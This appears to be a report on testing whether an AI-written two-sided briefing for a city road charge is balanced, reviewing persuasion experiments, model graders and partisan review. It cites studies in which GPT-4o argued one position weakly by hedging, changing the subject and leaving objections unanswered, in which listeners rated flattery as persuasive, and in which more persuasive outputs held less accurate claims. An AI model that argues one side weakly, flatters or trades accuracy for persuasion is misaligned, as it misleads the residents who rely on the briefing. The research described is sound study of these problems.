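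Weighting the two sides equally corrects for a difference in their numbers, but not for a difference in how strongly they feel. In the table, each side rates its own case about the same (7.1 and 7.0). The gap of −0.25 arises mostly because opponents give the case for the charge 4.3, while supporters give the case against it 4.9. The model may have written the case for the charge a little less well, or the opponents may be angrier. Asking people how strongly they hold their view would help show which is true. Ratings from undecided residents would also help, because they have less reason to favour either column, though they may also know less about what is missing.

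A gap this small could also be chance. If the personal gaps of readers on the same side have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with 50 readers on each side the 95% range around −0.25 runs from about −0.84 to +0.34. That range includes zero, so the council would have no good evidence that either case was stronger. How small a gap must be for a briefing to pass is a separate decision.

### Choosing between two arguments

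Rating scales have a further weakness, which is that one person's 7 is another person's 5. Asking "Which of these two arguments is more persuasive?" avoids this. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns many such choices into a score for each argument. If argument i has strength αᵢ and argument j has strength αⱼ, then the probability P that a reader prefers i is

P = e^αᵢ / (e^αᵢ + e^αⱼ), which is the same as ln(P / (1 − P)) = αᵢ − αⱼ.

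An argument that beats another 60% of the time leads it by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and one that wins half the time leads by zero. The scores can also be used to predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A leads C by about 0.81 and should win about 69% of the time. The prediction can fail if readers judge different pairs by different criteria, such as cost in one and fairness in another.

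In *Testing the power of arguments in referendums*, Loewen, Rubenson and Spirling (2012) applied the model to arguments about electoral reform during Ontario's 2007 referendum and found a bias towards the status quo. A similar bias in the city would help the case for keeping entry free, whoever wrote it.

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, used comparisons on a much larger scale. They took 12 British policy issues, such as a third runway at Heathrow and a tax on sugar, and wrote 14 kinds of argument for and against each, 336 in total. They adapted many of them from speeches in Parliament. In June 2019, 3,317 people each compared four pairs of arguments, and 28% of the time they answered that the two were about the same.

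Arguments that cited an expert body were the most persuasive on average, and metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives were the least. However, persuasiveness varied far more within each kind of argument than between kinds. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for the sugar tax, but among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day. So the council can't make its two columns equally persuasive by giving each column one expert, one cost figure and one comparison with a foreign city.

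In half of the pairs, one argument was for a policy and the other was against it. People might choose between these according to which side they already agreed with, and Blumenau and Lauderdale designed their model to allow for this. They split each argument's strength into three parts:

strength = baseline for that side of the issue + average for that kind of argument + the argument's own remainder.

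All the arguments on one side of an issue share the same baseline, which cancels out when a reader compares two of them, so comparisons within a side are fairly clean. Across sides, the baseline combines how good a side's arguments are with how many readers agree with it, and the strength gap the council wants to measure is mostly inside that baseline. If every reader picked their own side's argument, a sample with 70% supporters would give the case for the charge a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, regardless of how good the arguments were. An argument that wins 60% of the time has a lead of about half that.

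Pairwise comparison is therefore most useful for choosing which arguments to print. The council could show opponents of the charge the four printed arguments against it and others from the model's longer list, two at a time, and ask which is stronger. If they regularly choose the care workers' argument over the printed one about cameras, the draft has left out a stronger argument than one it includes. Supporters could do the same with the arguments for the charge.

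These tests need a fair number of readers. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment, each argument appeared in an average of 79 comparisons. If 79 people compared two arguments and 60% preferred the first, the 95% range for its lead in log-odds would run from slightly below zero to about 0.86. Eight arguments make 28 possible pairs, so even a two-page briefing can require many readers.

### Measuring the effect on opinions

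Readers can call an argument convincing without changing their minds, particularly if they agreed with it beforehand. To measure its effect on opinion, an organiser can randomly assign people to read only the case for the charge, only the case against, or neither, as a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in how many members already support the charge.

Suppose support is 50% in the control group, 58% among those who read the case for, and 45% among those who read the case against. Support rose 8 points with the case for and fell 5 points with the case against, so the gap in persuasive effect is 3 points, or 58 + 45 − 2 × 50. The control group's figure is doubled in this calculation, so any chance error in it is doubled too. The city would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

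Asking people's opinion on a finer scale, before and after they read, can reduce the number of test readers needed to a few hundred per group, because most people's answers barely change on their own. That might be reasonable for a national programme with many briefings, but it is a lot for one city, especially since the 200 residents in the deliberative poll can't also be the test readers.

Even a large experiment can mislead if opinion is already lopsided. When 85% of people support the charge, the best case for it can win over only the remaining 15%, while the case against it could change the minds of the other 85%. Residents will also read the two columns together, and an argument that persuades people on its own may have no effect once they have read the reply.

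Ratings and comparisons are much cheaper, so it matters whether they predict real changes of opinion. Blumenau and Lauderdale tested this in a separate experiment with different people. Arguments that the first group had judged more persuasive also changed the second group's stated opinions more, although the size of the effect varied greatly between issues. This gives some support to a council that can afford only comparisons, but evidence from spoken conversations with a model, described below, is less encouraging.

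### What happens when models argue both sides

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested what makes a model's arguments effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to use facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. Other techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, were less effective than using facts and evidence, and some were less effective than the plain instruction.

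Across the techniques, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of such claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between models, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

Most of these results concern conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word written messages, which are not much shorter than one column of the city's briefing. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a message by the same model, which puts the message's effect at about 7 points. A printed column can evidently persuade people too. This suggests counting the checkable claims in each column as a simple check. If the case for the charge contains nine and the case against contains three, the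 two probably differ in persuasive effect, even if all eight arguments are sound.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A council that tells the model to make the weaker column more persuasive could therefore close the gap in strength but introduce false figures, so it would have to check every new claim against its source.

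Facts don't always make a model more persuasive, either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models with the same instruction to use information. In the second experiment, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect on support from about 20 percentage points to 11. How far opinions moved in the conversations had no clear link with citing sources and numbers. It was most strongly linked with calls to action, such as suggesting that people contact their representative.

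That analysis was exploratory, and the link may not be causal. Still, it shows a problem with measuring an argument's strength by how much it changes opinions. "Ring your councillor this week" adds nothing to the case against a road charge and doesn't belong in a briefing, but a test of persuasive effect might give a briefing that included it a higher score.

Chen, Kalla and Le also reported results separately for each side. The models argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Every model had a larger effect when it argued for the policy than against it. The effects for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26 percentage points when arguing for and 12 when arguing against, and those for GPT-5 were 21 and 12.

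The experiment can't show that the models argue better for liberal policies, because each person heard the side they disagreed with. Opponents of the policies heard the case for them, and supporters heard the case against. The opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the paid survey site may have attracted unusually flexible ones. The result could also be peculiar to these two issues. Chen, Kalla and Le list all of these explanations without choosing between them.

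Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, removed the difference in audience by assigning the sides at random. People in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked with a model told to maintain that it had not gone far enough, some with one told to maintain that it had gone too far, and others with one given no position. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views.

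On an 11-point scale, the "not far enough" model moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough", compared with the control group. The "too far" model moved them only 0.38 points towards "too far". The model without a position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Transcripts of the conversations suggest that the effects differed because the model argued for the two positions differently. It introduced new evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. It hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations, much more often than in the others, and changed the subject in 55%, about twice as often. When people disagreed with the "too far" position, the model addressed their reasons only 24.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people who disagreed with "not far enough". In a written column, the same habits would appear as vague sentences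 and unanswered objections.

Listeners apparently didn't notice that one side had moved opinions more than twice as far as the other, since their ratings of how persuasive the model had been did not differ reliably between the two. This seems to contradict Blumenau and Lauderdale's check, but the tasks were different. Their readers saw two short arguments side by side, whereas each of these listeners heard one friendly voice arguing one position and had nothing to compare it with. Listeners also tended to rate GPT-4o as more persuasive when another model, acting as a judge, found that it had flattered them, but flattery had no link with actual opinion change. For a briefing, this means showing each test reader both columns.

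Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also assigned sides at random but found the opposite result. In their study, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and had three-minute chats with models about most of them. Some models had instructions to argue the conservative side, some to argue the liberal side, and some to discuss the topic naturally. Models told to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds that a person chose the conservative answer by 2.16, while those told to argue the liberal side multiplied the odds by 0.65. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing the conservative answer, a conservative chat would raise that chance by 18 points to 68%, and a liberal chat would lower it by 11 points to 39%.

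Here too, something other than the arguments may explain the result. Aldahoul and colleagues used different models for the two sides, choosing for each topic the most conservative and the most liberal ones they had measured. The conservative models may just have been better at persuasion.

| Experiment | How people came to hear each side | Side with the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalla and Le | Each heard the side they disagreed with | For the policy, which was the liberal side |
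| Frantzi and colleagues | At random, with one model arguing both sides | Feminism has not gone far enough |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | At random, with different models on each side | Conservative |

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether a model with no side to argue changes people's views. Frantzi and colleagues found that it did. Aldahoul and colleagues, who used much shorter chats and covered more topics and models, found no detectable effect, and could rule out an effect of the size they had decided in advance would matter. They also found no detectable effect from a model told to present both sides, which is mildly reassuring for two-sided text.

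Given this disagreement, a council can't correct its draft with a general rule, such as adding half a point to the conservative side. A road charge may not divide people along party lines anyway. Frantzi and colleagues' design is the best one to copy, because it uses the same model for both sides and randomizes who gets which side. But the study covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

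### Whether a model can do the judging

All of these methods need people because models are poor at predicting how strong people will find an argument, even though a model grader could rate the two columns in seconds and make thousands of pairwise comparisons.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four earlier experiments on political opinion. In two of the experiments, people had rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy from 1 to 7, so the gap between the two sides' ratings could be compared directly between models and people. On oil drilling and an immigration bill, the models' gaps matched people's moderately well, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.52 on Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. A tau of 0.4 means that, ignoring ties, models and people put 70% of pairs in the same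 order. On tax cuts and a student bill, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.18. No model got the direction of the gap right in more than half of the experimental conditions. Several models also declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues excluded them from some comparisons.

Part of this failure may not be a flaw in the models. The original experiments varied what people learned about the parties' positions, and this changed how people rated the arguments. A grader that ignored those positions would disagree with these people and might be a fairer judge, but it would not help predict what 200 residents will think of a briefing. Most of the models were also small or old.

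*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the judgments of eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.5, with real changes of mind. The data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. The models read the replies one at a time and judged whether each would have changed the poster's mind. They were wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from only 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight.

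It is hard for anyone to predict whether one person will change their mind, and Chen, Chen and Li didn't test how well other people would have done. The models might look better if compared with human predictors. However, their errors were systematic. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave less weight than people did to purely emotional appeals, though only about 60 replies were of that kind. They gave more weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, when these came with other appeals.

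Both tendencies could count against the care workers' argument, which is new to the debate and relies partly on sympathy for someone who pays to visit her patients. A model grader might score it below a familiar argument about lost trade that cites a business federation, and the council might then drop it as the weakest of the four.

Using several graders would not help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. The wording of the grader's instructions also matters. When Chen, Chen and Li told the models to judge as outside observers instead of playing the person who wrote the post, every model became harder to persuade. The change was larger for replies that used logic and evidence than for those that didn't. If one column relies on statistics and the other on personal stories, changing the instructions could therefore alter the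 measured gap between them.

Models are better at narrower tasks. When Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count checkable claims, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. A council could reasonably have a model count the claims in each column, mark vague sentences and list objections that have no reply, then let readers judge how strong the arguments are.

### A badly written case or a weak one

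If the council measures the gap properly, with equal weights and enough readers, and finds that the case against the charge is much weaker, then either the model wrote that case badly or there are fewer good arguments against the charge. The council cannot find out which by testing only the draft.

The study of feminism has the same problem. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o argued less well for the position that fitted its training less closely, and its hedging and changes of subject support this suspicion. But they accept that coherent, widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer. A human advocate short of good arguments might also hedge and change the subject. Random assignment doesn't help, because it balances the listeners but doesn't change the supply of arguments.

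If one side's arguments are weaker because the model argued a strong case badly, someone should rewrite them. If the case itself is weaker, the council can accept the difference, because Fishkin's standard doesn't require the two cases to be equally strong.

The most practical approach is to compare the draft with the best case people have written for each side. The council could ask the bus company and the motorists' association for their strongest arguments, edit them to the same length and layout as the draft, and have the same readers rate all the texts without knowing who wrote them. The draft's ratings in the table are the earlier ones, with each side given equal weight. The ratings of the human-written cases are also invented.

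| Text | Case for | Case against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | 5.70 | 5.95 | −0.25 |
| Best human-written cases | 5.80 | 7.00 | −1.20 |
| How far the draft falls short | 0.10 | 1.05 | |

The model wrote the case for the charge about as well as its supporters could, but wrote the case against a full point worse than its opponents could. The draft looked almost perfectly even on its own because the stronger case was poorly written. A test that looked only for a gap near zero would have passed this briefing and failed a better one that printed both human-written cases.

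The comparison can also show that a draft with a gap of −1.20 did not treat opponents better than supporters, at least by the standard of these writers. This would be the case if the draft fell equally short of the writers' versions on both sides. Because the same people rate both versions of each case, much of the effect of their opinions cancels out. The council would still want to weight the two sides' ratings equally, since opponents may be quicker than supporters to spot a poor version of their own case.

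The comparison proves that a more convincing text exists, but it can't rule out an even better one. The motorists' association may employ a professional writer while the bus company sends a letter from its timetable department, and the human gap would then partly measure their budgets. Asking two or three writers on each side would reduce this problem. A human-written case may also score well because it exaggerates, so someone has to check its facts before the readers see it. The comparison also can't reveal an argument that both texts lack.

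Human writing may not always set a high enough standard. *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) found that readers usually preferred counter-arguments by people on ChangeMyView to ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of its time. One of the models, PaLM 2, argued for the opinion it was supposed to oppose in about 10% of cases. But current models are far more capable and may well write better than a local association. If the model's draft beats the human version on both sides, the comparison no longer shows whether one column could be much better. The council could then have several models write each case separately and use the best version of each as the standard.

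Repeating the comparison across many briefings gives better evidence about the model. Suppose that, over forty local proposals, its arguments for change match the best human ones, but its arguments against change fall short by an average of 0.8 points. The merits of the proposals can't easily explain this, because each comparison is between the model's version and a human version of the same case. Opponents of change might have had better writers in most of those disputes, but the organiser would still have good reason to suspect the model, and to change the prompt or have someone else draft the arguments against change.

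A council with only one briefing doesn't need to know why one side looks weaker before acting. If the motorists' association has written a more convincing argument about cleaners' wages than the model has, and its figures are correct, the council can print the association's version. If a gap remains after both sides, several writers and more than one model have tried to improve the weaker column, the gap is more likely to reflect the arguments themselves, and the council should not even it out.

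## Review by partisans of each side

The motorists' association could improve on the model's case against the charge because its members make that case every week. A neutral reader can only compare the draft's two columns with each other. A committed opponent remembers arguments from meetings, letters and quarrels with neighbours, and can notice when one is missing or weakly stated. For example, someone who has worked out what the charge would cost a cleaner won't be satisfied with "Many drivers are unhappy".

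Opponents also have a reason to check a briefing closely. The philosopher of science Mayo quotes Ceci and colleagues, who expect each side in a research team of rivals to feel a "strong motivation" to test the other's predictions severely. But that motive gives an opponent of the charge no reason to point out that the briefing omits the best argument for it. A review therefore needs committed people from both sides.

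In a small experiment, *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models imitated one person's everyday messages and opinions. Five strangers picked some of the imitations as the real thing at least as often as the person's own answers, while seven acquaintances picked the person's own answers most often. The results are consistent with insiders noticing things that outsiders can't, but there were only twelve judges, and knowing a friend is not the same as knowing a cause.

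### The Program for Public Consultation

The fullest working example of partisan review comes from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, which runs surveys rather than mini-publics. Respondents read a short briefing online, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and then make a recommendation. Voice of the People's *Survey Reports* lists about a hundred of the program's reports from 2014 to October 2026, on subjects from the Postal Service to abortion.

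According to the Program for Public Consultation's *What is Public Consultation?*, policymakers and advocates on different sides may "propose and finally approve" the information and arguments. They can therefore add arguments that the staff left out. The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a lighter process for a 2025 survey, in which experts from each side reviewed the content to ensure that it was balanced and that the arguments were the strongest ones being made. Neither description explains what happens when an advocate refuses to approve the material, or what the reviewers changed.

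The questionnaire for that survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the full wording of each argument and the share of each party that found it convincing. One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as who gets a loan or a job. The 1,202 respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides and starting with one in favour.

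| Argument, in brief | Side | Republicans convinced | Democrats convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | For | 83% | 86% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | For | 86% | 84% |
| AI errors have already cost people their wages and homes | For | 86% | 84% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers on purpose, for profit | For | 85% | 83% |
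| Many AI programs treat minorities, older people and women worse | For | 77% | 79% |
| Government should wait for clear evidence, since caution hurts innovation | Against | 65% | 57% |
| Industry can set its own standards faster | Against | 69% | 60% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | Against | 66% | 60% |
| Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will fix this | Against | 66% | 54% |
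| Officials would build their own bias into the tests | Against | 73% | 69% |

All ten arguments convinced a majority in both parties, which is a good sign that neither side's list was filled out with weak arguments. But in both parties, the least convincing argument for the proposal convinced more people than the most convincing argument against it. The arguments for it convinced an average of 83% in each party, while those against it convinced an average of 68% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. That is a strength gap of about 16 points among Republicans and 23 among Democrats.

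Review by both sides evidently doesn't make the two cases equally convincing. Some of the gap probably comes from the readers' own opinions, because 79% of them ended up in favour of the proposal. The split by party doesn't show how much, because Republicans and Democrats were not on opposite sides of this dispute (84% and 81% were in favour). Separate ratings from supporters and opponents of testing would be more informative.

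The table also shows why it helps to hear from different kinds of opponent. The argument about officials' bias was the most convincing one against the proposal, and Democrats found it nearly as convincing as Republicans did. An author who thought of the opponents as technology companies might have written four arguments about cost and innovation and missed it. Footnotes in the questionnaire trace this argument to a campaign group and the first argument against testing to a think tank. The city could likewise name an organisation that makes each argument it prints.

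In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Democracy* asked 1,200 Americans about the program's own method, consulting the public. One argument against it began with the claim that too many Americans are "emotional, volatile and not all that smart". It convinced 55% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats. A more measured argument, that members of Congress should use their own judgment and not chase popularity, convinced 67% and 58%. Some critics of public consultation may well use language like the first argument's. Others would surely prefer to argue that few people have time to master a bill, which makes much the same point without insulting the people who are about to rate the argument. A reviewer from that side should have the right to replace a sentence like that opening one, especially when the organiser has an interest in the result.

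### Could a believer have written it?

The ideological Turing test is stricter than asking reviewers whether they approve of a text, since they may approve one they would never have written. In the original Turing test, a computer passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the political version on Econlib (2011), in reply to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan reasoned that people who can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters probably understand it.

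For the city's briefing, opponents of the charge would read several arguments against it, some written by the model and some by real opponents, and try to identify the ones written by people. If they can't, the model's arguments are at least not caricatures.

Ordinary people pass this test easily. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a trial in which 902 American partisans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with half of them pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans each read 16 of these statements and tried to tell which were real, with a bonus for correct guesses. They did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own party, and strong partisans did no better than mild ones. A statistical program sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, so the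 real and fake ones did differ in ways that human readers missed.

This result casts doubt on relying on partisans to spot a weak version of their own case. However, the readers judged whether a writer was sincere, not whether a case was complete. Most Americans have also heard the standard reasons for supporting each party, while few people could recite the case against a local road charge. The subject seems to matter, because Experimental History also mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people imitated supporters and opponents of Obamacare poorly.

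A British experiment by Brand, Brady and Stafford used arguments instead of personal statements. *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) describes how 600 people with strong views on veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccines wrote three reasons for their own side and three that an opponent might give. The researchers put everything into the first person and removed the sarcasm, and another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with each argument. An imitation passed if people on the imitated side agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with arguments written by their own side. The pass rates were 54% for vaccines, 64% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

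Since the pass mark was an average, roughly half of the genuine arguments would presumably pass too, so the imitators did about as well as believers or better. This is probably because outsiders choose the best-known arguments, which most members of a side agree with. The care workers' argument might score lower because few opponents of the charge had thought of it. A model could therefore pass this test with four familiar arguments and still omit the care workers' argument.

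Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest trial with a language model, reported in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. GPT-4 wrote messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations in the language of one American party, without naming it. The study had 4,955 participants, and those who read the messages identified the party correctly only 46% of the time. Yet the messages were about as persuasive as those written by professional political consultants, and more persuasive when they argued for right-leaning positions. A text can apparently persuade people without sounding like the side it argues for.

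Readers were guessing a party, not choosing between a real partisan and an imitation, so the 46% figure does not clearly show that GPT-4 failed Caplan's test. GPT-4 also had to argue some positions in the voice of a party that mostly rejects them. It is now an old model, and there seems to be no published trial of whether a side's own members can tell a current model's case from a believer's. Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude include the goal of being able to pass the ideological Turing test, as Fortune reported, but they don't show that Claude can pass it.

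Models have a recognisable style, which any such trial has to account for. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who had argued with the model correctly identified it as an AI about three times in four. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that people could tell human from AI-written justifications for choices more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. An opponent of the charge might therefore reject the model's case because it sounds like a machine, even if it makes the arguments they would use. The council could have one editor put all the texts into the same plain style before readers see them. It should also ask readers which text they would rather have represent their view and what the other one lacks, since the answers would help to improve the draft.

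A test with few readers also shows very little. If 20 people each judge one pair of texts and half are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 28% to 72%. If readers are guessing, the council would need about 155 independent judgments for an 80% chance of ruling out a detection rate of 60% or more. A council that can recruit only six partisans would do better to ask them to find faults in the draft.

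### What scientists do with their opponents

Adversarial collaboration is a way for scientists who disagree to investigate their dispute together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it because he was frustrated with rivals who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* sets out its main steps. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, collect it jointly, and publish the results together whoever turns out to be right. Since they choose the test before they know the result, neither side can easily dismiss the result afterwards.

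Mellers, Yuan and colleagues recently used language models to help two opposing camps design experiments together, as described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture, and whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and suggested initial experimental designs. The researchers refined these into two experiments and preregistered their plans. The error was larger when the group was also a minority where the viewer lived, and after seeing the results, the two camps' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

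Mellers and colleagues did not compare their AI-assisted collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so the models may have saved time or made no difference. They suggest that a model can seem more impartial than a colleague from either camp. The city could usefully adopt the same division of labour. A model can list the points on which two angry submissions really differ, and the two sides can then correct the list before anyone drafts a column.

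Some of those points will be factual, such as how much traffic will move to the ring road. Supporters and opponents could agree in advance on which cities are comparable and whose measurements to use, then print whatever those measurements show. No experiment can settle whether the charge is fair, but the sides can still agree on who will rate the briefing, how to weight the ratings, and how large a gap would require a rewrite. Agreeing on these rules is much easier before anyone has seen the scores.

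### A procedure for the city charge

The council could recruit eight reviewers: three supporters of the charge, three opponents, and two people it would affect in unusual ways, such as a care worker and a disabled driver. The reviewers on each side should have different reasons for their view. The opponents, for example, might include a shopkeeper, a member of the motorists' association and a campaigner for low-paid commuters. The council would pay all the reviewers the same amount and keep its transport department, which proposed the charge, off the panel.

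Before seeing the draft, each of the eight writes down the five considerations they most want residents to read, so that they don't merely react to the text, as an advisory committee might. They then have two one-week rounds to request changes, under rules that vary by part of the text.

| Part of the briefing | What a side may demand | What happens at deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Its own column | Any addition, replacement or rewording within the word limit | The side decides, once a fact-checker has cleared the figures |
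| The other side's column | Correction of a false or misleading claim | The fact-checker decides and publishes the reason |
| Background facts | Addition, removal or rewording | The briefing gives both sides' figures, with sources and what each one measures |
| Names and labels | A neutral term | The briefing describes what happens: "drivers pay €8 to enter the centre" |
| Options | An extra option, such as a rebate | Two reviewers from different groups are enough to include it |

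Suppose the opponents replace the line about unhappy drivers with an argument that €8 is 8% of the day's pay for a cleaner who earns €100, but only 1.6% for a lawyer who earns €500. Supporters object that most cleaners in the city take the bus. That, if true, is a good argument for the supporters' own column, but it doesn't entitle them to delete the calculation. They could ask for a correction if the opponents had written that most cleaners would pay.

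The council logs every request in a public table with the old wording, the proposed wording, the person who asked, the reason, the source and the decision. A language model can keep this table and mark conflicting requests, while a named official is responsible for each decision. After the second round, each reviewer approves the text, approves it with reservations or refuses. Those who refuse may print 50 words of explanation at the back, but they can't stop publication. If all three reviewers on one side refuse, the council should collect approval ratings from a much larger sample to find out whether ordinary people on that side agree with them before it uses the briefing.

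Reviewers may act strategically. An opponent who expects to lose could reject every version to discredit the whole event, or save the best argument for the panel session, when supporters will have less time to reply. Reviewers gain little from obstruction under this procedure, because nobody has a veto and each side controls only its own column. The public log also makes it embarrassing to demand the removal of a correct figure. The procedure can't stop a side from holding back an argument, although this would be harder for three reviewers with different interests than for one lobbyist, because they would have to coordinate. There seems to be no direct study of how often partisan reviewers behave like this, so the council should treat a refusal as a reason to recheck the text, not as proof that it is unfair.

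A more serious problem is that two sides may not cover all the views. People who want a €15 charge, a rebate or a complete ban on cars in the centre don't fit neatly into either trio. The two extra reviewers help, but the council is unlikely to guess every group it has overlooked. It could publish the draft during the first week and promise a written answer to anyone who reports a missing consideration. Some people, such as a care worker whose employer supports the charge, will not want to object in public. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, describes a system for group decisions in which members tell an AI their minority opinions privately and the AI presents them to the others as its own. The council's clerk could pass on private objections in a similar way, but should label them as coming from a resident.

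Agreed text can also turn bland. If both sides must accept every sentence, they will keep "some residents may face additional costs" and cut the calculation about the cleaner. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* warns that removing confrontation from an argument between people with clashing interests leaves their conflict invisible and unacknowledged. This is the main reason to let each side control its own column and require agreement only on the shared background. The Maryland surveys show that review by both sides can leave strong language in place. Their arguments for testing AI include a description of the companies as "often reckless in their pursuit of profit", and their arguments against it include a warning about a "whole pre-testing bureaucracy".

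### Models as stand-ins for partisans

A council with forty proposals may not find eight reviewers for each. It could instead have one model read the draft as a motorist and another as a bus passenger, and have each list the changes that reader would demand. This might help. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports the improvement named in its title, and a disagreeing model might also benefit an author who has read a draft too many times. But the experiment tested predictions, which have right answers, and didn't involve checking a document for gaps.

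Most of the other evidence is discouraging. In a study comparing models' judgments with real changes of mind on Reddit, Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can reproduce the spread of opinion in broad demographic groups but misrepresent particular subgroups and topics. Motorists who drive between clients in this city are a narrow subgroup, so models may misrepresent them too. Models also argue more mildly than people do. On yes-or-no questions, Kim and colleagues found that 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. A simulated opponent of the charge may therefore accept a mild version of the case against it, because the model would have written something similar.

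Using the same model to imitate both sides could also make the draft less balanced. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match the beliefs they expressed beforehand. If a model leans towards road charges, it may make a stronger case for changes when imitating a supporter than when imitating an opponent. A simulated critic may also have little influence on the people it is meant to challenge. *Who Does What?* describes an experiment in which a model played devil's advocate against the majority in a group, with limited effect on how well the group used advice from an AI.

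None of these studies gave simulated and real partisans the same briefing and compared the faults they found. The council could do this on its first few proposals by running the models first and keeping their requests from the human reviewers until both lists are complete. Suppose the human reviewers find 20 valid faults and the models find 15, with 10 on both lists, for a total of 25 different faults. The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, would put the total at 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, suggesting that five faults remain. The method assumes that faults found by one group are no more likely than others to be found by the other group. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher, and the remaining faults are likely to be unusual omissions.

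If the models regularly find most of what the human reviewers find, they can do the first round of review, leaving people more time for the second. People should still give the final approval, because members of the motorists' association can question a person who conceded too easily, but not a model that played a motorist.

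## Experiments on deliberation with AI

Most experiments on deliberation with AI test a model as a discussion partner or as a mediator that helps a group agree on a text, not as the author of the briefing that people read beforehand. Some of their methods would still work on the city's draft, such as measuring how much of each side's opinion ends up in a text. Their results about agreement apply less well to a briefing, because a mediator looks for sentences that everyone can accept, while a briefing has to include the arguments that people disagree about. Other experiments examine how people react to a text when they know that AI wrote it, as the 200 residents presumably will.

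### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

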